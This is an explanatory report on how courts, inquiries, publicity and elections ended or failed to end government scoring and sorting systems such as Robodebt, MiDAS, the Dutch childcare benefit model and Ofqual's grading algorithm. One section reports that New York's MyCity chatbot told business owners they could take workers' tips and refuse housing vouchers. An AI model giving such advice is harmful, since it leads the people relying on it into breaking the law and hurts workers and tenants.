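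The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool with the help of Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology. They argued that the tool amounted to racial discrimination and reinforced itself, since more refusals for a nationality could make it rate later applicants from the same country as riskier. In August 2020, before the hearing, the Home Office announced that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but it did not accept the allegations.

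The withdrawal gave the claimants a quick victory, and visa applicants no longer faced the tool. But as in the Swedish case, the main legal question went unanswered. No judge decided whether sorting people by nationality in this way had been unlawful, so other departments had no ruling to follow and people the Home Office had refused had no judgment to rely on. It is unclear whether officials wanted to avoid a precedent, expected to lose, or decided the tool was not worth defending, but the effect on the law is the same.

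### What it costs to sue

Organisations brought or supported every one of these cases, probably because litigation is expensive. In Idaho, Winmill ordered the state to pay $400,234.26 for the plaintiffs' legal work over the first four years. The state wanted to defer $173,547.50 of that, including fees for investigating the budget tool. Winmill refused because the plaintiffs could not have made their case without understanding the tool. He later awarded another $115,380 for their effort to make the state meet a deadline.

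American civil rights law allows successful plaintiffs to recover their legal fees, which makes long cases possible for groups that can wait years for payment. The Houston district paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees as part of its settlement. In Arkansas, a federal judge in a separate lawsuit over one man's care hours ordered the state to reimburse $8,007.30 for taking sworn testimony, according to Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Three other Arkansans later settled a due process case against state officials for $460,000, which included both their compensation and their lawyers' fees and costs, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

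Dutch courts award much less in costs. The SyRI claimants' side won €3,250.51, including €1,900.50 for lawyers, so their organisations had to find other money or rely on lawyers willing to work for low fees. The court also refused to consider the claims of the two writers who had sued as individuals, so the case could not have succeeded without the organisations.

High legal costs also affect which systems end up in court. Few people are likely to pay to sue over a risk score that led only to an inspection, even if they learn of it. The absence of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that a system is lawful.

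### Do courts retire algorithms?

No court in these cases held that a government may not use software to score or sort people. Each ruling left the government a way to continue, and some governments did.

| System | Time from filing to main ruling | What the government could still do | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 22 months | Pass a new law with stronger safeguards | The government gave up SyRI |
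| Idaho budget tool | 4 years, 2 months | Improve the tool and the appeals | The old tool was still in use in March 2025 |
| Arkansas RUGs | 16 months | Adopt the algorithm again with proper notice | The state restored it by emergency rule |
| Houston teacher ratings | About 3 years | Use ratings that teachers could verify | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings they could not verify |
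| Polish profiling | About 2 years | Put the data rules in a statute | Parliament abolished profiling |
| South African grant vetting | 18 months | Appeal, or write new rules | The vetting continued during the appeal |

A procedural ruling can leave an algorithm in use, as it did in Arkansas. Soon after Griffen's decision, the state adopted an emergency rule that let it continue using the algorithm. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that Griffen held the state in contempt the following week. But the state's supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, because it found that the emergency rule complied with Griffen's order to enact a rule properly.

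The state also had a reason not to return to its old process of relying on nurses' discretion. Legal aid lawyers argued that it could, but a federal Medicaid official told the state that it could not, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state then issued another rule, and by the time the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* in 2019, Griffen had dissolved his injunction.

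Idaho's tool has lasted much longer. The state was still using the formula nine years after the 2016 ruling, although the ACLU of Idaho says the ruling "struck down" the formula. In a settlement Winmill approved in January 2017, the state promised a new tool and aimed to finish it in two years. It missed that goal and then a court deadline of June 2022.

Idaho's replacement, an assessment called the SIS-A, had the same problem as the original because its publisher would not let participants see the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including during appeals, was unconstitutional. The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, so the state had to look for another tool. Idaho lost years of work to the same compromise the Houston judge reached, in which a company keeps its secrets and the government finds another method.

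In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), Judge Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the state's health department in civil contempt. He faulted the department for deciding on its own to postpone its new assessment, the SIS-A, without looking for extra money or asking the court for more time. The department said that federal officials wanted it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time, as a condition of pandemic funding. Winmill did not blame officials for choosing the SIS-A, since they had consulted a group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers.

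Judge Winmill made the state pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring, but he refused to restrict the old tool further because he thought this would delay its replacement. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". According to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), the department was "back to square one" that January. The money that legislators had set aside for new services under the settlement was now a possible target for budget cuts.

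Still, the people who sued in Idaho have gained a great deal. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* states that participants' budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since July 2011 until the new process is ready. The court has protected them from the tool's cuts for years but has not removed the tool. A count of abandoned algorithms would either leave out that benefit or wrongly include Idaho's tool.

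The effect of these rulings seems to have depended largely on whether the government still needed the system. Poland's job centres could help people without the profiles, and Houston's school board had already let its contract for the ratings lapse in 2016. But Idaho and Arkansas had to divide limited Medicaid money among thousands of people every year, and South Africa has to vet millions of applicants. Six well-known cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that courts are most likely to end systems that governments can do without. When a government still needs the system, a ruling is more likely to lead to a new notice, a new rule or a long search for a better formula.

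## Why did some unlawful systems run for years after the first warnings?

People often object to a system long before someone sues and court records begin. In Australia, government lawyers questioned the legality of Robodebt before it had produced any debts, and it then ran for more than four years. Michigan's MiDAS, which accused unemployed people of fraud, and a Dutch model that selected childcare benefit claims for checking also harmed thousands of people before the agencies changed their approach. All three governments later paid compensation, and the Dutch government is still paying.

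### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly between fortnights, which officials called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay money.

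Averaging annual income was a problem because the law based most benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on a benefit with no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the fortnights when she truthfully reported no earnings. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each fortnight on the benefit, which adds up to a false debt of A$5,850. These rates are illustrative, but the real calculation went wrong in the same way.

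Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary. Officials had seldom used the method before Robodebt, and usually only with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of a regular income, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released the summary. When Human Services tested averaging in 2014, just over 95 percent of the averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand.

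### Warnings inside the Australian government

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt, and both received repeated warnings. Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services handled benefit law and policy.

| Date | Who raised concerns | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | Human Services kept developing the proposal |
| January 2015 | A Social Services official, who strongly advised against it | Human Services took references to averaging out of its draft brief |
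| Early 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services | The head of the department did not engage with her concerns |
| From December 2016 | Benefit recipients, welfare groups and journalists | The minister changed the process but kept averaging |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member | Human Services neither appealed nor changed its method |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a private law firm | Social Services paid the bill but left the advice in draft |
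| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors | Human Services took five months to ask for a more senior opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers | The minister ended the use of averaging in November |

The first warning could have ended the project. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, reports that Social Services received advice in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief in which officials told him the plan would need a change in the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and included a false assurance that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

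The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected this finding. The commission also referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared Morrison and the other three of corrupt conduct, and referred no one for prosecution because they did not have enough admissible evidence.

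By January 2017, public criticism was intense. Human Services replied that averaging was a long-standing practice and a last resort, and that people had the chance to correct the figures. It also said that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. That figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because the department could create a debt by averaging whenever someone failed to supply better information.

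The department renamed the program, added a manual step before averaging, and suspended averaging in some cases until August 2017. These changes made the system easier to use but did not fix the legal fault.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might have exposed the fault that year, but Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice from his office. It then sent that advice along with newer advice that contradicted it, and falsely said that Human Services had changed the scheme to address the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman gave substantial weight to the department's assurance that Robodebt was lawful. Both departments then cited his April 2017 report to defend the scheme.

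Human Services had another chance to learn about the scheme's problems from PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy it had hired to help fix them. The consultants had almost finished a critical report when, according to the royal commission, the head of the department decided they should not deliver it.

### Tribunal decisions that changed nothing

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal agencies' decisions. In March 2017 Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that someone owed money. He told Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

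Carney later made four similar decisions, and many other members also rejected averaged debts. A minister put the total at at least 424 cases, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times reports that another 114 decisions accepted averaging, although the royal commission found that those decisions did not consider the relevant law. On these figures, members rejected averaging in about four out of five decisions.

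None of this stopped the scheme, because each decision applied only to the person who brought the case. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other people with debts based on averaged income were unlikely to know about them. Human Services could have appealed to a higher level, where the arguments would have become public, but it accepted its losses and kept averaging other people's incomes. Social Services discontinued an appeal against one 2018 decision. A government lawyer had noted that the case would make the question of legality public and undermine the department's whole approach.

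Human Services considered itself entitled to continue because tribunal members disagreed with each other. This is a poor defence, since the obvious way to resolve the disagreement was to appeal. The department also did not tell tribunal members about earlier decisions it had lost and had not appealed.

### The 2019 court cases

The effects of a court challenge were harder to limit, because a ruling by a federal judge would have affected every debt calculated by averaging income. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Five days later, Human Services recalculated her debt. In March, the government's solicitors wrote in draft advice that she had good prospects of winning. The royal commission found that the department's strategy was nonetheless to avoid a ruling on averaging.

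In June 2019 a second woman, Deanna Amato, sued. The government had taken her tax refund to pay a debt calculated by averaging. It later returned the money, but her case could continue because she could still claim interest. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law, and in October another lawyer told the government that it had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

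The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not receive the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and later that month it conceded Amato's case. So a confidential legal opinion triggered the withdrawal, but the government might never have asked for it if Masterton had not sued.

### Refunds and settlements

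The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government promised to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. The Federal Court of Australia formally recorded those promises in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), when it also approved a class-action settlement. People received about A$112 million from that settlement in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

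The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Some suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In 2024, two former claimants used this evidence to seek an appeal against the settlement. The government agreed to pay more. The attorney-general announced the deal in September 2025 and called it potentially the largest class-action settlement in Australian history (Rowland, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*).

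Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer the payments and A$13.5 million for legal costs, a total of up to A$548.5 million. A company that funded part of the litigation receives A$35 million of the compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be roughly A$3,500 if all the remaining compensation went to them.

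Most people whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. People who never paid can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Others can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a death that an averaged debt contributed to. It excludes people who received a letter but supplied income details that officials then used to calculate their debts. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after averaging stopped.

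The New Daily puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so the figure probably includes debts that people never paid.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The state had recently been through a severe recession in which unemployment peaked at 15.3 percent, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan, 2024).

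MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers reported. Like Robodebt, it could average earnings, spreading a quarter's pay evenly across its weeks and so assigning income to weeks when a person had not worked. The agency then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the person did not reply within about ten days, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without human review. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

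Legal aid lawyers noticed a growing number of these cases, and in April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. That August, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone, after doing so for 22 months. The lawsuit is the most likely trigger. Official measurements of the error rate came only after the agency had stopped the practice.

Most of the fraud findings that were checked in MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment claims system, turned out to be wrong. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That figure could have overstated the error rate, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But the unemployment agency then reviewed about 22,000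 automated findings and judged 93 percent of them wrong. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases in all, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, and Sander Levin, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a review of every automated case.

The agency's full review, finished in 2017, found that 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong. The error rate was lower, but still 44 percent, in the roughly 22,000 other cases where staff had taken some part in the decision.

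The agency repaid about $21 million, but compensation for the wider harm took much longer. Claimants sued for damages in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). The state argued that they had sued too late, and later that they could not claim money for a breach of their constitutional rights. Michigan's supreme court rejected the second argument in July 2022, and the state settled for $20 million that October. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the settlement left out some wrongly accused people because it covered only those who had first lost money after a certain date.

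MiDAS also stayed in use after the scandal. Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and later awarded Deloitte, a consultancy, a $78 million contract to replace the system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described the replacement as a future project. By the definitions used here, Michigan repaired MiDAS in 2015 and withdrew only its power to decide fraud cases alone.

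### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit. Developers trained it on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but could not see why they had scored high. Until 2018, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model was separate from SyRI, the welfare-fraud system that the Hague court rejected in 2020.

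The model was only part of the scandal. A fraud team also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to parents who used them. After a check, the office could reclaim the whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs. This rule caused the worst financial damage, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

Parents who had used one agency in Eindhoven began objecting in 2014, with help from the lawyer Eva González Pérez. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, advised that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. That August the national ombudsman also recommended compensation, for 232 families, but the office took another two years to agree.

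Officials argued that the law required them to reclaim the full amount. The country's highest court for such cases, part of the Council of State, had repeatedly agreed with them, which gave them a better defence than Human Services had in Australia. They also said they needed to know applicants' nationality because some foreign residents were not entitled to benefits.

The two practices ended separately. In October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation and allowed smaller, proportionate repayments. The benefits office stopped using the risk model in 2020, around the time the Dutch data-protection authority found its use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. By then, press reports and questions from members of parliament had made the scandal a national issue.

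*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published that December, concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed parliament for passing a harsh law and judges for upholding the harsh reading of it. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry reached similar conclusions in 2024 and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

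Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. More than 69,000 people applied, and officials had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). About 60 percent of recognised victims received the minimum after a full assessment, and the multi-year budget for compensation and support is €11.3 billion, according to the government's answers to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

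Parents can also claim for additional losses. Another 286 did so in April and May 2026, after the 31 March deadline, according to a letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. The government aims to finish compensating all parents financially by the end of 2027, according to an earlier letter in the same publication. The work also includes help for children, former partners and bereaved relatives. The benefits office had set aside Sandra Palmen's advice nine years before she signed the February 2026 progress report as state secretary (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

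### What caused the delays?

The most obvious reason Robodebt continued is that the government had budgeted for its savings. It expected the scheme to save A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, so ending it would have left a large gap in the budget. The royal commission concluded that the focus on promised savings meant stopping was never an option. The scheme ended up saving an estimated A$406 million and costing A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back. That was a net loss of A$565 million before the latest settlement.

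Money mattered in the other two countries too, but the evidence that it delayed withdrawal is weaker. Michigan's debts help explain why the state wanted to find more fraud, and its fourfold penalties gave the agency an incentive to continue, yet the agency stopped automated findings within two years. Dutch ministers expected extra fraud checks to pay for themselves, but a 2013 fraud scandal involving Bulgarian migrants had also put them under political pressure to be strict, so it is hard to separate the financial motive from the political one.

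In all three cases, the agency made people prove they had done nothing wrong. Robodebt went back to 2010–11, so people had to find payslips several years old. Michigan's claimants had to answer a questionnaire they might never have seen, and Dutch parents had to document every payment, often without learning which document was missing.

This burden was unfair and hid the errors. About 60 percent of the people in Robodebt's 2015 pilot did not respond to the department, many more than officials had assumed. An agency that treats silence as confirmation will record a debt or a fraud case when it should record that it doesn't know. Its own statistics then make the system appear to work. This explanation fits the three cases best of those considered here.

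The explanation that agencies avoided precedents by confining disputes to individual cases fits Robodebt closely. Human Services accepted hundreds of defeats without appealing, and recalculated Masterton's debt once she sued. The Michigan agency also lost most appeals and carried on, but there is little evidence that it settled them to avoid a precedent. Many people there never appealed in time because the agency had failed to notify them properly. In the Netherlands, a precedent favoured the benefits office and made further appeals almost hopeless for years.

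The royal commission recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that involve significant points of law and making sure senior officials see them. This would have helped in Australia, where the tribunal was mostly right, but it would have done little for Dutch parents, who needed the judges to change their minds.

Split responsibility also helped keep Robodebt going. According to SBS, Holmes observed during the hearings that Social Services had legal advice it did not give to Human Services, while Human Services asked for advice it never received. Even so, managers at Human Services knew that Social Services considered the plan unlawful. The division let each department avoid asking the question that would have obliged it to act. The commission recommended that officials attach any such legal advice to budget proposals, and that they finalise draft advice within three months or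 record why they had not.

The Dutch government had a similar division. The social affairs ministry was responsible for childcare benefit law and the tax authority applied it, so each could treat the harshness of the rules as the other's problem. In Michigan, one agency ran the system and could change it, although private companies had helped build it. That may be one reason Michigan acted sooner, but one case is not enough to establish this.

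Officials also controlled what outsiders knew, which these four explanations leave out. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, which the royal commission described as one of the best opportunities to end Robodebt, failed because officials deceived him. Dutch members of parliament also struggled for years to get complete answers from ministers. The royal commission recommended that the heads of Australian departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

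## When do press reports, protests and elections end a system?

Robodebt lasted partly because each person saw only their own debt, and officials could settle disputes one by one. Journalists and protesters can reveal that a system exists and gather enough cases to show a pattern, without waiting for a judge. The minister or mayor in charge may then suffer politically within days. In England, this pressure ended an exam-grading algorithm four days after pupils saw their results. But New York City kept a chatbot for almost two years after reporters showed that it was giving businesses unlawful advice.

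### England's A-level grades

English universities choose students mainly by their A-level exam results. The government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have received and ranked the pupils in each subject. Because the teachers' grades were much higher than usual, Ofqual used an algorithm to bring them down.

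For most classes, the algorithm ignored the teachers' grades and kept only their rankings. It began with the share of pupils at the school who had achieved each grade in that subject over the previous three years, then adjusted the share for the ability of the new class:

new share = past share + r × (q − p)

Here q is the share of this year's pupils whom Ofqual would expect to get the grade, based on their earlier exam results, and p is the same share for the school's previous pupils. The third term, r, is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

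Suppose 10 percent of a school's chemistry pupils had received an A or better in the past. Based on earlier exam results, 15 percent of this year's class of 20 would be expected to do so (q), compared with 10 percent of past classes (p). Because Ofqual has earlier results for every pupil, it adds the full difference of five percentage points, which raises the school's share to 15 percent, or three pupils. If the teacher had given six pupils an A, those ranked fourth, fifth and sixth would drop to a B, however good their work was. Ofqual then made a final adjustment to keep the national totals in line.

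Ofqual's algorithm relied on schools' past results, so it treated outstanding pupils at schools with poor results especially badly. Past results are a poor guide to a handful of pupils, so Ofqual let teachers' grades stand in classes of about five or fewer and gave them some weight in classes of up to 15. This favoured small classes, because the algorithm lowered about 39 percent of teachers' grades overall. Private schools have more small classes, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which are often large.

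The reversal took less than two weeks from the first protests, which began in Scotland:

| August 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 August | Scottish pupils received grades from a similar process, and many objected |
| 11 August | Scotland restored teachers' grades, and England offered appeals based on mock exams |
| 13 August | English pupils received their A-level results, which Prime Minister Boris Johnson called robust |
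| 15 August | Ofqual published rules for the mock-exam appeals and withdrew them the same day |
| 16 August | Pupils protested in London |
| 17 August | Ofqual and Williamson announced that pupils would get their teacher's grade if it was higher |

Williamson made the U-turn two days after ruling it out. He already knew of the faults. In July, a parliamentary committee had warned that the process could disadvantage some groups of pupils, and Jon Coles, a former senior education official who ran a large group of schools, had told Williamson that the grades would often be wrong.

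The main change in August was that hundreds of thousands of families learned the outcome on the same morning. Pupils could compare their results with the grades their teachers had predicted for their university applications, and Ofqual's statistics showed which kinds of school had gained. Universities were already filling places, and results for younger pupils were due on 20 August. Officials could also use the teachers' grades instead. Few other systems in this record have affected so many people at once and had a replacement so readily available.

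Lawyers were also preparing challenges, but the government gave way before any court ruled. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, later told members of parliament that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept the method. His statement is unusually direct evidence that public opinion ended a system.

### Oregon's child-welfare tool

The evidence is much less clear in Oregon, where the Department of Human Services had used its Safety at Screening Tool since 2018. When someone called a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, the tool estimated the risk that the child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another investigation. Staff considered the score when deciding whether to send an investigator.

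On 29 April 2022, the Associated Press published an investigation into the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that had inspired Oregon's. It reported researchers' concerns that the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. Within three weeks, Oregon's department emailed staff that they would stop using Oregon's tool at the end of June.

The email said the decision followed "extensive analysis" and would reduce disparities in which families the department investigated. A spokesman gave the Associated Press a different reason, that the tool would not work with the state's new screening process, and declined to elaborate. Both reasons could be true. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had already raised concerns about the tool, had also contacted the department again after the story appeared.

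The department was probably already moving towards a replacement when the story came out, since it is unlikely to have done an extensive analysis and chosen a new screening process in under three weeks. The story probably affected when the department acted or how it explained the change. Allegheny County, the main subject of the story, kept its tool, so the reporting alone was not enough to make an agency drop its tool.

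Oregon replaced its risk score, which was learned from past cases, with a structured set of questions that several other states already used to screen calls. If software turns the answers into a recommendation, the new tool is a fixed-rule system and the change counts as a substitution. A standard procedure still influenced whether an investigator visited a family.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

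New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It is a borderline case because it gave users advice but made no decisions about them. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported with two local partners that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. For example, it said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

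The reporters could show this easily because anyone could type a question into the chatbot. To test a fraud score, they might have needed leaked files or a long fight over public records. Even so, the city did not quickly withdraw the chatbot. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but said the city should fix it and not run away from it. The city strengthened its warnings to users and kept the chatbot online.

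A warning did little to fix the problem, because the chatbot was meant to save small businesses the trouble of looking up the law, and an owner who has to check every answer saves little. But Adams had promoted the chatbot as a sign that he was modernising the city, so removing it would have been embarrassing, and the people it misled were scattered and might never learn that the advice was wrong.

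His successor, Zohran Mamdani, had no such attachment. In January 2026, weeks after taking office, he announced that he would end the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable" and citing a cost of about half a million dollars. He was explaining how he would deal with a budget gap of billions, so the savings can't have mattered much, and the chatbot was more useful to him as an example of the previous mayor's waste.

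The reporting supplied that example, but the change of mayor triggered the withdrawal. An election can end a system even if few people base their vote on it, because the new leader can blame the mistake on the old one.

### City bans on facial recognition

City councils can ban a technology before it causes a scandal in their own city. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and other cities followed. Campaigners pointed to research showing that some systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, but many also opposed accurate systems because police could use them to track people.

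Boston's council voted to ban facial recognition on 24 June 2020, the same day that The New York Times reported on Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The shared date is weak evidence that the story caused the vote, because civil liberties groups had been campaigning in Massachusetts for a year and the council had already held a hearing. Boston's police commissioner had also said he was not interested in the technology until it improved, so the ban changed little for his officers.

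Bans have been harder to maintain where police wanted the software. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, when violent crime was rising and the police and mayor were asking for more tools, the city loosened the ban to let officers look for suspects in violent crimes. Virginia's legislature heavily restricted local police use of the technology in 2021, then allowed many uses the following year.

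The early results in New Orleans did little to justify lifting the ban. Politico obtained records from roughly the first year and found that police had made only about 15 searches. Six produced a match, and three of those matches were wrong. That is too few searches to measure accuracy, but the records contain no sign that the ban had been preventing many arrests.

Police can also get around a ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other police forces to run facial recognition searches for them. In 2025 it found that New Orleans police had received live alerts for about two years from a private network of cameras that scanned passing faces, although the city's 2022 rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief had paused the alerts that April. A council that bans its own city's use also needs a way to find out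 what officers get from other forces or private networks.

### Britain's checks on claimants' bank accounts

Two British governments have dropped plans to use banks' data to check benefit claims, but officials are now testing such checks. The first plan, from the Conservatives, would have given the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) new powers to obtain information from banks. The government dropped it before the 2024 general election, and Big Issue's *DWP plans to spy on benefit claimants' bank accounts* describes campaigners celebrating a "huge win".

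In *Government's bank spying plans binned* (2024), Big Brother Watch, a privacy group that had opposed the plans, credits "months of fierce campaigning" for their defeat. This is only partly convincing. The powers were part of a much larger data bill, and the whole bill fell when the election cut short the time left in parliament. The campaign may have slowed the bill enough to keep it from passing in time, but no minister had decided that the bank checks were wrong.

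The election had helped end the first plan, but Labour won and soon revived the idea. Pring (2024), in *Kendall’s comments show new bill to order banks to ‘spy’*, compared a statement by the new work and pensions secretary, Liz Kendall, with an earlier Conservative press release and concluded that the new bill would draw on the old one. Campaigners writing in Big Issue complained that Labour had resisted similar powers in opposition only months before.

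The resulting law, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, lets the DWP compel banks to provide information about accounts that receive universal credit, pension credit or employment and support allowance, as Sullivan explains in *Benefits and banks*. The government sends banks a list of "eligibility indicators", and the banks search their records for accounts that may break the rules. The full list is secret, but the consumer group Which? gives two examples that the DWP has shared: having more than £16,000 in savings while claiming universal credit, and appearing to be abroad for more than four weeks while receiving pension credit.

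This is data matching, and the banks do the first stage. IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) says they can disclose balances but not full statements. Civil Service World's *Spring Statement* reports that the DWP has promised to involve a human in any decision that may affect someone's benefits. A flagged balance could still mislead, for instance if the money belongs to someone else, so much will depend on how carefully the human reviewer checks.

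In November 2026, news reports appeared to announce the end of these checks. *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) relayed reports that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for universal credit. *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending* (Jeffery, 2026) attributed the abandoned plan to Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, and linked it to the £16,000 limit.

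But the main system has continued. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), on 9 November, the day Lynch's article appeared, the DWP listed the three benefits covered by the 2025 law and said it was in a "test-and-learn phase" before using the checks more widely. Two days later, IBTimes UK also described the checks as still being tested.

Healey most likely dropped an additional check on new applicants and kept the power to check people already receiving benefits. The two are easy to confuse because, when Reeves set out her plans in March 2025, budget documents said checks on "potential" universal credit claimants would come into force under the same law as checks on existing ones, Civil Service World reported. The checks on potential claimants were expected to save £200 million in 2029–30. If this reading is right, Healey cancelled a proposal, and no system in use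 has ended.

Without an explanation from Healey, we can't tell whether he dropped bank checks because of the campaigners who had fought them for years. Dropping the checks also risked losing votes. Jeffery cites a YouGov poll in which 54 percent of Britons wanted welfare spending reduced, up from 41 percent a year earlier, and notes that the Conservatives used the decision to accuse Labour of surrender. The new chancellor might have had doubts about privacy, cost or whether the checks would work.

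### How much did publicity cause?

These cases differ in how strongly they suggest that publicity ended a system. The A-level reversal is the best evidence, because Williamson defended the policy until the protests and then abandoned it without any new technical finding. The evidence from Oregon is weaker because a replacement was probably under way. For MyCity, the long delay suggests that the reporting mattered mainly once someone else was in charge.

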